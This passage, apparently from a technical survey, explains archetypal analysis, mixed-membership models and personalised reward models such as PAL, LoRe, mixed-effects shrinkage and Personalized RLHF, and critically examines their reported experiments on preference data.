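Suppose people of one type answer yes with probability 0.9 and people of another type with probability 0.1. Someone who is three quarters the first type and one quarter the second answers yes with probability 0.7. The algorithm searches for the types and blends that make the observed answers most probable. In simulations with ten questions and six known types, this version recovered the types better than the original method. Seth and Eugster treat that result as a sanity check because they generated the data from their own model.

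They then analysed a 1997 survey in which 2,958 winter tourists in Austria said whether they took part in each of 25 activities. Their six archetypes include a "minimal" tourist, who goes skiing and has about an even chance of dining out, and a "cultural" tourist, who never skis and always visits museums. A "maximal" tourist does almost everything, but few real tourists resemble this type, and the model fits those few relatively badly. An archetype can therefore represent an extreme that few people in the population come close to.

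Grade-of-membership models use the same probability formula. Seth and Eugster trace the idea of ideal types with graded membership to Max Woodbury and Jonathan Clive's 1974 work on clinical judgement, which *Archetypal Analysis* also cites as a forerunner. *A Spectral Method for Identifiable Grade of Membership Analysis with Binary Responses* (2023) calls the pure types "extreme profiles" and each person's weights "membership scores".

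Unlike archetypes, these profiles don't have to be blends of real respondents. Seth and Eugster give the example of three documents, one about subjects A and B, one about B and C, and one about C and A. A model with free profiles could represent them as blends of three pure subjects, even though no document is about only one, whereas archetypal analysis could only return the documents themselves. Free profiles can therefore capture extremes that no respondent reaches, but the data constrain them less, so they may describe types of people who don't exist.

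Partial membership is attractive for modeling political opinions. *Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Mixture of Products of Multinomial Distributions* (2024) criticizes latent class models for forcing each person to conform fully to one political type. *A Variational EM Method for Mixed Membership Models with Multivariate Rank Data* (2015) applies a partial membership model to people's rankings of public policy options. It describes one 40-year-old Spanish woman as 63 per cent in one subgroup and 37 per cent in another. For a 68-year-old British man, it attributes an odd ranking on drug policy to a subgroup whose answers carry little information. If a model put him wholly in one group, that ranking would distort its estimate of the group's preferences.

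A blend model can fit data well even when people aren't blends. *When Is Membership Graded?* (2026) studies the simplest case, with two types and one measurement per person. For a symmetric population of blends, it constructs a population of two ordinary groups with the same mean, variance and three other standard summaries of a distribution's shape. The two distributions are hard to tell apart, so a single score per person is weak evidence about whether people are blends.

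### The personalities of software engineers

In *Archetypal Personalities of Software Engineers and their Work Preferences*, Kosti, Feldt and Angelis used archetypes to connect personality with preferences. They surveyed 276 master's students in software engineering in Gothenburg between 2010 and 2012. The students filled in a 20-item questionnaire covering five broad personality traits and answered questions about how they liked to work. After the researchers removed incomplete answers, 168 students remained.

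Four of the five traits tended to vary together, so the researchers kept only conscientiousness and the most representative of the four, extraversion. With two traits, they could draw the results on a flat map, but this left out agreeableness, emotional stability and imagination. They tried different numbers of archetypes and chose four, because adding more barely reduced the error.

| Archetype | Extraversion, conscientiousness | Closest student | Preferences of students near it |
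|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed extravert | 18.1, 7.3 | 18, 7 | project start-up, "softer" management work |
| Relaxed introvert | 4.7, 11.1 | 5, 10 | one part of development, short contributions, technical work |
| Meticulous introvert | 9.0, 20.0 | 9, 20 | one part of development, projects from start to end, technical work |
| Meticulous extravert | 19.1, 19.7 | 19, 20 | the entire process, project start-up, "softer" management work |

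Each student received four weights. One student, for example, was 81 per cent relaxed extravert. For each work question, the researchers tested whether students who gave different answers had different weights. In the clearest result they reported, the 79 students who preferred to be responsible for the entire development process had higher weights on the meticulous extravert than the 89 who preferred one part (p = 0.002).

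An earlier cluster analysis of the same data found only two groups, which students struggled to interpret. Kosti and colleagues argue that four archetypes are more informative and easier to discuss, since each closely matches a real student. They had not yet measured the teaching benefit systematically.

The evidence linking the types to preferences is modest. Nine questions and four weights make 36 possible tests, of which about two would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. The link between relaxed introverts and a preference for short contributions rests on only six students who had that preference. The four types also sit roughly at the corners of a square, and students spread evenly over two scales would produce much the same four types.

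Cutler and Breiman's own simulation points to the same difficulty. They drew 1,000 points from a single bell-shaped distribution, discarded about 5 per cent of them from the outer edge, fitted four archetypes and repeated this 100 times. The archetypes gathered at the ends of the cloud's long and short axes, although the population had no types. Researchers therefore have to use other methods to test whether people fall into natural types.

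### Outliers, starting points and imaginary people

Because archetypes sit on the boundary, a few unusual people can determine where they go. For example, if one person at (0, −5), who intensely dislikes warmth or exaggerates that dislike, joins the original 100 and we fit three archetypes, leaving the archetypes at the three groups gives an error of 25, all from the newcomer. Moving the dissenters' archetype to the newcomer reduces the error to 10, but the ten dissenters are then represented at (0, 0), as if they had no preferences.

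Eugster and Leisch (2010), in *Weighted and Robust Archetypal Analysis*, acknowledge that one outlier can break the solution. They therefore give less weight to people whom the current archetypes fit badly, although statistics alone can't be used to distinguish an outlier from a small minority. This weighting would help the ten dissenters against the newcomer, but it could hurt them when there are too few archetypes. In the two-archetype solution, the error per person is 0.71 for the dissenters, 0.28 for the warmth-lovers and zero for the majority, so the dissenters would lose influence first.

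The number of archetypes, K, matters just as much, and analysts usually choose it informally. They plot the error against K and stop at the "elbow", where further archetypes bring little improvement. In the example, the error falls from 60 with one archetype to 12.7 with two, a drop of 79 per cent, and to zero with three. Because the plot shows total error, a small group has little effect on where the elbow appears. If the example had only one dissenter, two archetypes would remove 94 per cent of the error, and most analysts would stop there.

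Defenders of the method recommend additional checks. The survey by Alcacer and colleagues describes a formal criterion that penalises extra archetypes and tests of whether repeated runs produce the same types. In its analysis of US Congress members' votes on 16 bills, the fit improved steadily with each added archetype, and solutions with up to four archetypes were reproducible. Such tests can rule out types that are artefacts of a particular run, but they don't establish that every minority has its own type.

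Blends can become ambiguous when the number of archetypes exceeds the number of features by more than one. Suppose the two features are detail and warmth, and the four archetypes are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Someone with no preference on either feature could be described as an even blend of the two detail archetypes or of the two warmth archetypes, and these descriptions have nothing in common. The analyst needs an extra rule to choose between them.

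The algorithm can also get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no single step improves although a better one exists. Cutler and Breiman ran it from 500 random starting points on each of three datasets. It never got stuck with two archetypes, but with five it did in 73 per cent of runs on the soldiers' head measurements, 45 per cent on the air pollution data and 76 per cent on measurements from a fusion reactor. They dealt with this by running it repeatedly and keeping the best result, which always appeared within the first five attempts. Later methods choose starting points that are far apart, which makes poor solutions less likely.

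Another objection is that an extreme type may not describe any real person. Cutler and Breiman reply that archetypes are "not wholly mythological", because each is a mixture of people in the data. That requirement rules out faces with negative distances, but it doesn't ensure that anyone matches the archetype. The archetype at (−0.40, 0.60) is a mixture of 60 per cent warmth-lover and 40 per cent dissenter, and nobody in the population has those tastes.

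Archetypoid analysis, a later and stricter variant, requires every type to be an actual member of the dataset. With three types, this requirement doesn't increase the error in the example. With two, the second type has to be a member of one of the minorities, and the error is 20 whichever minority it comes from. By this criterion, describing 20 people who love warmth as indifferent is therefore as bad as describing ten people who dislike detail as lovers of warmth.

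## Reward models that blend shared prototypes

Some reward models, unlike archetypal analysis, learn types and blends together, directly from people's choices. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) proposed one way to do this in the preprint *PAL* (short for "pluralistic alignment"). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) then published a conference version with new experiments. LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, uses a simpler form of this idea.

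### Ideal points

PAL builds on the ideal-point model, which Clyde Coombs published in a psychology journal in 1950. Each person has an ideal point in a space of features and tends to prefer whichever option is closer to it. If d_A and d_B are the distances from the two options to that point, then

P(A over B) = h(d_B² − d_A²)

where h is an increasing function that equals one half at zero. People choose almost at random when the options are equally far away and more consistently as the gap grows. If h is the logistic function σ, this is a Bradley–Terry model in which an option's score is minus its squared distance from the ideal.

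Scoring responses by their distance from a person's ideal can represent someone who wants a moderate amount of something. Suppose three responses have detail levels of 3, 6 and 9. If a person's ideal is 6, the responses' negative squared distances are −9, 0 and −9, so the middle one ranks first. A single weight on detail could not rank the middle response first, because the score would rise or fall steadily with detail.

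The algebra is still close to the weighted sums used so far. For a response with detail v and a person with ideal q,

−(v − q)² = −v² + 2qv − q²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. This leaves −v², which everybody shares, and a personal weight of 2q on detail.

PAL makes each person's ideal point a convex combination of K learned prototypes:

q_u = a_u1 p_1 + … + a_uK p_K, with the weights on the simplex

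With prototypes at detail levels 2 and 8, an even blend has its ideal at 5. Averaging the two prototypes' scores gives −(v − 5)² − 9, which is the same preference because the constant 9 also cancels when two responses are compared. A blend therefore represents someone with moderate tastes, and it poorly describes someone who wants one-line answers to some questions and essays for others.

### Fixed and prompt-dependent ideals

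The version called PAL-A gives each person u one ideal point q_u for all prompts. Distances between a language model's embeddings may not match people's sense of which responses are similar, so PAL-A also learns a function f, usually a small neural network, and measures the distance between f(x, y), for prompt x and response y, and f(q_u). Blending ideal points is still equivalent to blending scores if f is linear, but not if f is a general neural network.

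In PAL-B, the ideal depends on the prompt:

r_u(x, y) = f(y) · q_u(x), where q_u(x) = a_u1 g_1(x) + … + a_uK g_K(x)

Each prototype is now a function g_k that turns a prompt into a direction, and a response scores highly if its vector points the same way. One prototype could give high scores to short answers for factual questions and to full working for mathematics problems. But a person's blend weights stay the same across prompts, so the model will fit someone badly if their preferences match one prototype on politics and another on cooking, unless a further prototype combines those preferences. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because PAL-A can take more engineering to train well.

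### Training and new users

Both versions learn everything together:

1. Start with random prototypes, a random f and random blend weights for each person. A softmax function, which turns any K numbers into positive shares that sum to one, keeps the weights on the simplex.
2. Draw a small batch of comparisons from the pooled data, along with the identifier of the person who made each one.
3. Compute each person's ideal from their current weights, score the two responses and calculate the loss, which is high if the rejected response scores better.
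4. Adjust f, the prototypes and the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeat with another batch.

Everyone's comparisons affect f and the prototypes, but only a person's own comparisons directly affect that person's weights. The "Tiny" models, which need less compute, leave the underlying language model unchanged and train a two-layer network on its embeddings. The "Large" models also adjust the language model.

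To add a new user, the developer freezes f and the prototypes and fits only the K blend weights to a few of that person's choices. With two prototypes, the developer estimates a single number. If the person hasn't made any choices yet, the developer can use the average weights of existing users, which places the new user at a shared centre.

For a linear version of PAL-A, Chen and colleagues prove that the excess error for a known user shrinks roughly in proportion to √(K/m), where m is the number of comparisons per person. The number of comparisons needed per person therefore grows with K rather than D, the number of entries in the embedding. This holds if the training data include at least of the order of D² people. For an embedding with 768 entries, D² is about 590,000, far more people than any dataset discussed here contains, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of why sharing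 helps than as a guarantee for current systems.

More comparisons can't improve predictions for someone whose tastes lie outside the prototypes' convex hull. In the example of 100 people, a linear model with prototypes only at (1, 0) and (0, 1) treats the dissenters as lovers of warmth. For two equally warm responses, it therefore gives a dissenter an even chance of choosing the less detailed one, however many comparisons it has, when the true probability is 0.73. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding prototypes over time, which would require a developer to notice that the model fits some users badly.

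### Planted tastes

PAL's best results come from data in which the researchers decided what people would disagree about. They started from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset in which users chose between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. They divided 234 users into two equal groups and assumed that one group liked cold, bluish images and the other liked warm, reddish ones. In a selected share of pairs, they either tinted the chosen image with the group's favourite colour or tinted the rejected image with the other colour.

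Across the whole population, the tint is almost useless for predicting a choice, because blue marks the chosen option in one group and the rejected option in the other. A model that can identify a person's group can predict the choice from the tint. Both versions of the paper report that, when the ratio of tinted to original pairs was 1, PAL-B predicted 95.2 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 75.4 per cent for a single reward model. This gap shows that PAL can discover a strong division without group labels, but it doesn't show how often real users divide so cleanly.

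The conference version reports a similar test on text, using paid workers' comparisons of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Li and colleagues had already altered the data so that most of the ten busiest workers always preferred the longer summary and the rest always preferred the shorter one. The large PAL-B model scored 92.8 per cent with two prototypes and 60.0 per cent with one. For new users, whose preferences the researchers had also assigned by length, it scored 91.6 per cent after ten comparisons each.

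The best earlier method, from Li and colleagues, scored 91.1 per cent for known users but only about 55 per cent for new ones. Much of the gap between it and PAL on new users arose because PAL could learn from ten of their choices, while Li and colleagues' method treated all new users alike.

### Real choices

On real comparisons of the summaries, extra prototypes made almost no difference to accuracy. In the preprint, PAL-A was trained on only the choices of the ten busiest workers. Its accuracy for these workers was 59.3 per cent with one prototype, 59.7 per cent with five and 59.5 per cent with ten. On a fuller version of the dataset, Chen and colleagues tried every number of prototypes from one to ten, and overall accuracy stayed between 61.2 and 61.5 per cent. The conference version reports the length test instead.

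Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data collection, which they say had removed the disagreement. The workers followed a rubric, a set of instructions on what makes a summary good, and the organisers dismissed those whose performance fell short. Such a procedure measures how well people apply the organisers' standard. Pick-a-Pic's users had also received criteria for judging the images, and they disagreed on only 701 (5.6 per cent) of the 12,487 pairs that more than one of them had labelled. Chen and colleagues therefore used PAL with a single prototype for the original images. It scored 70.5 per cent on test pairs, compared with 68.0 for a leading image reward model, but this gain can't come from blending.

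The rubric is a plausible explanation, but the summary results could also reflect a weak model. The preprint used a small network on frozen sentence embeddings. In the later length test, the comparable Tiny version of PAL-A scored only 52.9 per cent with one language model's embeddings and 73.0 per cent with another's, even though the two groups had opposite preferences. We would therefore expect a flat line from one prototype to ten if the workers agreed, but also if they disagreed about qualities that the embeddings captured poorly.

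In an independent test, accuracy was modest on less constrained choices. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) assembled a benchmark from 723 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. They chose hard cases by selecting prompts that seemed suitable for personalisation and pairs of answers on which five AI judges disagreed.

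| Test data | PAL on a 3-billion-parameter model | PAL on an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 60.6 ± 5.6 | 56.7 ± 5.8 |
| PRISM | 56.8 ± 1.8 | 54.2 ± 1.7 |

PAL scored above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but lower than a developer might expect from the planted tests. The median user supplied only seven comparisons in the Chatbot Arena data and 22 in PRISM. Variational preference learning, which is based on continuous traits, scored about 58 per cent on PRISM with both models.

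### LoRe: blending reward functions directly

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, does not use ideal points. Bose and colleagues based it on collaborative ranking, which represents preferences as a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Most of the table is empty, but if every row is a combination of the same K basic rows, a few comparisons per person can be enough to fill it in.

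Because language models can always produce new responses, LoRe replaces the basic rows with K reward functions that can score any text:

r_u(x, y) = a_u1 R_1(x, y) + … + a_uK R_K(x, y), with the weights on the simplex

In the experiments, each R_k is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding from an existing, frozen reward model. Training learns only 4,096 weights for each R_k and K weights for each person. With five functions and 1,000 people, that makes 25,480 parameters, compared with about 2.4 million for PAL as Bose and colleagues configured it.

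If y is the response a person chose, y′ the one they rejected and m_u the number of comparisons they made, training minimises

Σ_u (1/m_u) Σ log(1 + exp(r_u(x, y′) − r_u(x, y)))

where the inner sum covers that person's comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with one change. Dividing by m_u gives each person equal influence on the shared functions, however many comparisons they made. PAL adds up the loss over all comparisons, so its busiest raters count for more. With LoRe, the ten dissenters would make up a tenth of the objective even if everyone else supplied ten times as much data per person. They would still be only a tenth, so a model with too few functions could still sacrifice them.

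For a new person, the developer minimises the same loss over that person's K weights alone. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe's formula, with R_k(x, y) = g_k(x) · f(y). The two systems therefore represent people in the same way and differ mainly in how they build the shared functions.

A developer could use LoRe to personalise a chatbot by training one language model for each shared function and combining the models according to a user's weights. Bose and colleagues cite earlier work that combined models in this way, but they tested only how well LoRe predicts choices.

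### LoRe's original results

The LoRe paper reports large gains on three datasets, but Eldagla and colleagues later found that a preprocessing error in the released code had affected the reported accuracies. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly, first for people in the training data and then for new people.

| Dataset | Single reward model | PAL | LoRe |
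|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 86.3 / 86.4 | 85.0 / 86.5 | 94.3 / 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, least diverse | 93.2 / 93.1 | 91.7 / 91.8 | 96.0 / 96.1 |
| Reddit summaries | 60.0 / 60.0 | 64.1 / 64.9 | 65.0 / 66.2 |
| PRISM | 64.0 / 61.0 | 70.8 / 59.0 | 71.0 / 71.0 |

The Reddit test used real choices by 40 workers. Twenty were known from the training data, with 100 comparisons each, and 20 were new, with 50 each. When Bose and colleagues raised the number of comparisons per known worker from 100 to 150, LoRe's lead over the single reward model, averaged across known and new workers, fell from 5.6 percentage points to 2.8. In the PRISM test, 643 people were in the training data and another 643 were new, with fewer than four training examples each on average.

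The gains were clearest on PersonalLLM, but its users were artificial. The dataset contains 10,402 prompts with responses from eight language models, each scored by ten existing reward models. Bose and colleagues gave each user ten random non-negative weights that summed to one, and used them to average each response's ten scores. They recorded the user as preferring the response with the highest average to the one with the lowest. Each user's preferences therefore came from a convex combination of ten reward functions, which is the form that LoRe assumes.

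Success on such data shows that LoRe can recover blends from 45 comparisons per person when the blends exist, but not that human preferences take this form. Seth and Eugster's simulations have the same limitation for archetypes.

The artificial users also varied less in kind than the labels suggest. Bose and colleagues drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares, and changed one parameter, α, to make users more or less diverse. The sum of a person's squared weights measures how concentrated those weights are. It is 1 for someone who follows a single reward model and 0.1 for an even blend of all ten. On the usual reading of the notation, its expected value is (1 + α) / (1 + 10α), which is 0.99 in the most diverse setting (α = 0.001) and 0.55 in the setting labelled "near uniform" (α = 0.1). A person with a 70–30 split between two reward models would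 score 0.58. Even the most blended population therefore consisted largely of people close to one or two types, and the most diverse one was almost a group mixture.

These groups also didn't disagree very much. Even in the most diverse setting, a single reward model predicted 86 per cent of choices, so the ten reward models must usually have agreed about which of two responses was better. The test contained few people like the ten dissenters, whose preferences are directly opposed to the majority's.

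### Prototypes and archetypes

The training losses of PAL and LoRe depend only on the score the model predicts each person would give each response. Different sets of PAL's prototypes, or of LoRe's shared functions, can produce identical scores, so neither training objective ensures that they are the extreme types in a population.

Suppose people's weights on detail range from −1 to 1. Linear prototypes at −1 and 1 can represent everybody, but so can prototypes at −3 and 3, which describe tastes that nobody has. The second solution represents the person at 1, who has the strongest taste for detail in the population, as a mixture of two thirds the prototype at 3 and one third the prototype at −3. Both solutions make the same predictions, so the loss can't be used to choose between them.

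Finite data can even favour the more distant prototypes. If someone picks the more detailed response every time, the loss per comparison falls from 0.31 to 0.05 as the score difference rises from 1 to 3. Moving the prototypes outwards can therefore reduce the loss by making the predictions more confident, although the person may be no more extreme than anybody else. PAL-B limits this by fixing the length of each prototype's vector at one, but the prototype still doesn't have to match any person's taste.

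Too few prototypes cause the reverse problem. Chen and colleagues simulated a population with three distinct groups. A single prototype settled near the centroid of all three. With two prototypes, one settled near one group and the other about midway between the remaining two, much as the second archetype did for the warmth-lovers and dissenters. With three, each group got its own prototype. In a similar run, accuracy rose from 72 to 84 and then 91 per cent as the number of prototypes increased from one to three. When the simulated people were blends of three types, two prototypes landed near two of the types and missed the third.

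A developer who wanted true archetypes could follow Cutler and Breiman and require each prototype to be a convex combination of people's estimated weights. In the example about detail, this would rule out −3 and 3 and leave −1 and 1 as the only pair that fits everybody. The developer could instead penalise the size of the region that the prototypes enclose, which would push training towards the smallest region that fits people well. A stricter rule would require at least one real person at each prototype, as archetypoid analysis does. In PAL, this rule would need some tolerance, because the softmax never gives anyone a weight of exactly one.

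These rules work only if the estimates for individuals are reliable, since the people who look most extreme may be those with the noisiest data. Suppose each person compares four pairs, roughly the number in LoRe's PRISM test, and the responses in each pair differ only in their level of detail. Someone who doesn't care about detail has a one in eight chance of choosing the same way every time. Among 643 such people, about 80 would appear to have a strong and consistent taste, and the archetypes would be fitted to them. Shrinking estimates toward a shared centre would make these false extremes less extreme, but it would do the same to real dissenters with equally little data.

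## Reward models that add a personal offset to a shared centre

Models that describe people by their offset from a shared centre usually have shrinkage built in, whereas it is optional in models that blend prototypes. In these offset models, a person's weights are w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is the shared centre and δ_u is that person's offset. Someone who has made no choices yet is at the centre, and each choice can move them away from it.

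### Fixed and random effects

The form comes from mixed-effects models, also called hierarchical models. Statisticians use them for data that come in clusters, such as several exam results from each of many pupils. The average that all pupils share is a fixed effect, and each pupil's departure from it is a random effect. The model treats these departures as draws from a distribution and estimates its spread from everyone's results. *PEBS* traces its version to Henderson's work on linear mixed models (1975) and Efron and Morris's work on shrinkage (1973). Recommender systems use a simple form when they add a viewer's and a film's average departures to an overall mean rating.

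Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, apply the idea to choices between AI-generated images. They score each image on 50 visual dimensions and look for the centre and the offsets that maximise

Σ_u Σ log σ((w̄ + δ_u) · Δ) − γ Σ_u ‖δ_u‖²

where the inner sum covers person u's comparisons and Δ is the chosen image's scores minus the rejected image's. The first part rewards accurate predictions, as in any Bradley–Terry model. The second part, whose strength γ the developer chooses, penalises long offsets.

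Without the penalty, the split between centre and offset would be arbitrary, because we could add 5 to the centre and subtract 5 from every offset and no prediction would change. The penalty makes the best offsets add up to zero, so the centre is the average of everyone's fitted weights.

The penalty also limits how far a few choices can move a person's estimated offset. Without it, the estimated weight on detail would grow indefinitely for someone who picked the more detailed response in all five of their comparisons. Using a squared penalty is equivalent to assuming that offsets follow a bell-shaped distribution around zero and choosing the most probable offset given the person's choices. The more alike people are, the narrower that distribution and the heavier the penalty should be.

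### How quickly an estimate leaves the centre

The effect is easiest to derive for a single weight that we can measure directly, with some noise. Suppose we have n readings y_1, …, y_n of one person's weight on detail. Each reading has noise variance s², and people's true weights have variance τ² around w̄. The most probable offset δ minimises

Σ (y_i − w̄ − δ)² + λδ², where λ = s² / τ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives n(ȳ − w̄ − δ) = λδ, where ȳ is the average of the readings. Solving for δ and adding the centre gives the estimate:

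w̄ + n / (n + λ) · (ȳ − w̄)

The person's own data therefore have a weight of n/(n + λ), and the centre has a weight of λ/(n + λ). The two weights are equal when n equals λ.

In the population of 100 people, the average weight on detail is 0.6 and each of the ten dissenters has a weight of −1. Suppose λ is 10 and a dissenter's readings average exactly −1. After n readings, the estimate of the dissenter's weight is 0.6 − 1.6n/(n + 10).

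| Readings | Weight on the person's own data | Estimate for a dissenter | Estimate for a majority member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 38% | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 50% | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 67% | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| 90 | 90% | −0.84 | 0.96 |

The dissenter's estimate is positive for the first five readings, zero at the sixth, and negative from the seventh on. Shrinkage removes the same fraction of each person's offset, so the dissenter's estimate is always four times as far from the truth as the majority member's.

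A λ of 10 is realistic for this population. People's weights on detail have a variance of 0.44. One choice between two responses a unit of detail apart is about as informative as a measurement of a person's weight with an error variance of 4 to 5, which is about 10 times as large. A dissenter would therefore need about seven comparisons between responses that differed only in detail. Most PRISM participants judged more sets of answers than that, but those answers differed in many ways.

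When a person's dislike of detail is milder, the model needs more readings to get the sign of their weight right. The sign stays wrong until n exceeds λ · w̄ / |w_u|, so someone with a weight of −0.5 needs more than 12 readings and someone with a weight of −0.1 needs more than 60. The error matters less for these people because they have weaker preferences about detail.

### Protection from noise, and its price

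The table assumes that the noise in the readings averages out perfectly, which rarely happens with only a few readings. Suppose we have four readings from each of the 100 people, with a noise variance of 4.4, the value that makes λ exactly 10. We can then calculate the average number of people in each group who would appear to dislike detail.

| Group | Without shrinkage | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
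| 10 dissenters | 8.3 | 3.2 |
| 20 warmth-lovers | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| 70 in the majority | 11.9 | 0.6 |

Without shrinkage, about 30 people appear to dislike detail, but 22 of them don't. With shrinkage, only about five appear to, and three of them actually do. Neither method gives a developer the right count of people who dislike detail, because the unshrunk estimates triple it and the shrunk ones halve it.

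Shrinkage reduces the expected squared error from 1.10 to 0.31 across the population, mainly because it prevents people who aren't dissenters from being mistaken for them. For the dissenters, it raises the error from 1.10 to 1.40. With only one or two readings each, dissenters would also do better with shrinkage because their own data would be so noisy, but from the third reading onwards they would do better without it.

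*PEBS* reports a similar trade-off on real data. It applies the formula above to each PRISM participant's use of the rating scale, estimating a starting level and a slope that convert the reward model's score into that person's rating. The root-mean-square error was 25.5 points out of 100 with one shared conversion, 23.7 with a separate fit for each person and 23.3 with shrinkage. Shrunken fits beat the shared conversion once a person had supplied five ratings, while separate fits without shrinkage needed 20 to match it. Shrinkage helped 71.9 per cent of raters and hurt 28.1 per cent. The paper recommends a separate check on minority raters when a decision depends on people with rare, extreme views. It also warns that shrinkage is strongest for people with few ratings, who may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups.

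These corrections can't show whether shrinkage hides opposite tastes. Converting the scores never changes which of two responses ranks higher as long as a person's slope is positive, and it was positive for all but one of the 1,394 raters. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) uses personal terms in a similar way. Eight clinicians rated possible answers to questions about mental healthcare, and a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model gave each clinician an offset and a slope around shared scores. The slope lets one clinician separate good answers from bad ones more sharply than another. Two clinicians who rank the answers in opposite orders still share one set of scores, so the model preserves differences in strictness better than differences in judgement.

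Bai and colleagues add the offsets to the preference weights themselves, so an offset can reverse a preference. They tested this on data from 631 users of Pick-a-Pic, the dataset of image choices described earlier. Personal weights predicted choices more accurately than one shared set, by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points depending on how much data each user had supplied. The gain is surprisingly large because users in this dataset rarely disagreed about the pairs that more than one of them had labelled.

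The mixed-effects form itself contributed much less. Estimating the centre and offsets together, rather than fitting each person separately, added 1.1 points for users with 21 to 30 training pairs and 0.7 points for those with 31 to 60. It added nothing for users with 11 to 20, although in theory people with the least data should gain most. The comparison probably understates the value of shrinkage, because the separate fits also pulled each person toward a common set of weights. Accuracy peaked at a moderate penalty, and Bai and colleagues conclude that too strong a penalty keeps the model from capturing individual tastes.

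### A centre for each group

A developer could avoid pulling dissenters toward the majority by giving each group its own centre. If the developer knew who the ten dissenters were, their centre would be −1 and their estimates would be right before they made any choices. In practice, a developer is more likely to know a characteristic only loosely related to taste. Suppose ten dissenters and ten majority members belong to one known group, such as speakers of a particular language. The group's centre is 0, so with λ still at 10, a dissenter's estimate after n readings is −n/(n + 10), which has the right sign from the first reading. Estimates for the group's ten majority members become less accurate, because they now start at 0 instead of 0.6.

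The other 80 people have a centre of 0.75. A dissenter placed in their group would need eight readings to get the right sign, one more than with a single centre for everyone. Group centres therefore help a minority only to the extent that the groups match the disagreement.

Demographic groups may not match the differences between people well. *PEBS* tested whether six characteristics of PRISM participants, including age, region, education and political orientation, could account for differences in their rating scales. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and starting level remained significant, and it explained less than 2 per cent of the variance. Demographic centres would have been a poor substitute for individual estimates of rating scales, although they might work better for differences in values. Personalized RLHF offers the option of learning the groups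 from people's choices instead.

### Personalized RLHF

Li and colleagues designed personalized RLHF to adapt the language model itself. The system learns an embedding for each user, a short block of numbers that it puts before the prompt like a few extra words. In the experiments, the block was usually ten words long. The language model and the embeddings train together, so one language model can serve everybody.

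The main version adds an offset to a generic embedding:

e_u = e_0 + o_u

The generic embedding e_0 represents what users have in common, and a new user gets e_0 alone. Adding a user's offset to e_0 resembles w̄ + δ_u, but the resulting embedding passes through a neural network, so doubling the offset may not double its effect on the person's predicted preferences.

The other version is a cluster-based user model. It learns K cluster centres v_1, …, v_K and describes each user as a weighted combination of them:

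e_u = w_u1 v_1 + … + w_uK v_K

The weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so the model is less restrictive than the blends in PAL and LoRe.

Training uses every comparison twice, once with the person's own embedding and once with the generic one:

total loss = α · (loss with e_u) + (1 − α) · (loss with e_0)

Both losses are the DPO loss, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The generic term ensures that e_0 works on its own. When Li and colleagues dropped it by setting α to 1, accuracy for known users rose slightly, but accuracy for new users fluctuated wildly during training. The formula does not penalize the length of the offset, so Personalized RLHF has a shared centre without the explicit shrinkage of a mixed-effects model.

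### Long and short summaries

Li and colleagues tested the method on the altered Reddit data that Chen and colleagues later used for PAL. Li's team had randomly assigned 70 per cent of the workers to prefer long summaries and 30 per cent to prefer short ones. The ten busiest workers supplied the training data, and seven of them preferred long summaries. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly.

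| Method | Majority | Minority | New workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 74.8 | 25.1 | 55.4 |
| Personal offsets | 89.3 | 94.4 | 55.3 |
| Personal embeddings without e_0 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 54.8 |
| Two clusters | 82.3 | 51.2 | 55.0 |
| Five clusters | 89.2 | 94.8 | 54.6 |

Ordinary training mostly followed the majority, as expected from the lemmas on pooled choices. Using either personal offsets or five clusters nearly eliminated the minority's disadvantage. Removing the generic embedding lowered performance by only about two points, so the shared centre was useful but far from essential.

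Accuracy for the minority was close to chance, even though two clusters should have been enough for two opposite tastes. Results also varied widely among the three minority workers, with a standard error of 9.3 points. PAL later succeeded on this data with two prototypes, which suggests that the problem was the training rather than the number of groups. Still, a developer who relies on learned group centres can't assume that one of them will represent the minority.

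The simulation doesn't test shrinkage where it matters most, which is when each person supplies few comparisons. Each minority worker supplied about 2,200 training comparisons. With that many, even a mixed-effects model with a λ of 10 would give more than 99 per cent of the weight to the person's own data. In a larger run with 40 workers, the 14 in the minority still supplied almost 900 comparisons each, and offsets predicted 95.1 per cent of their choices.

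The trained model wrote empty summaries for the three workers who preferred short ones, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour, because someone who always prefers the shorter of two texts should like an empty one best. But a real reader who wants brevity presumably still wants a summary. A penalty on offsets would make such extrapolation less extreme, and an ideal-point model could represent a preferred length directly.

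### Offsets and clusters on PRISM

Li and colleagues also compared the two user models on PRISM, which contains real people's preferences. All the systems, including ordinary DPO, received text describing each user's background and stated preferences, so the comparison measures what the learned embeddings add to that description. GPT-4o played the role of the user and judged which system's response was better.

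| User model | Wins over ordinary DPO | Wins over the response the user had chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Personal offsets | 64.5% (49 of 76) | 60.5% (46 of 76) |
| 10 clusters | 61.8% (47 of 76) | 61.8% (47 of 76) |
| 100 clusters | 65.8% (50 of 76) | 60.5% (46 of 76) |

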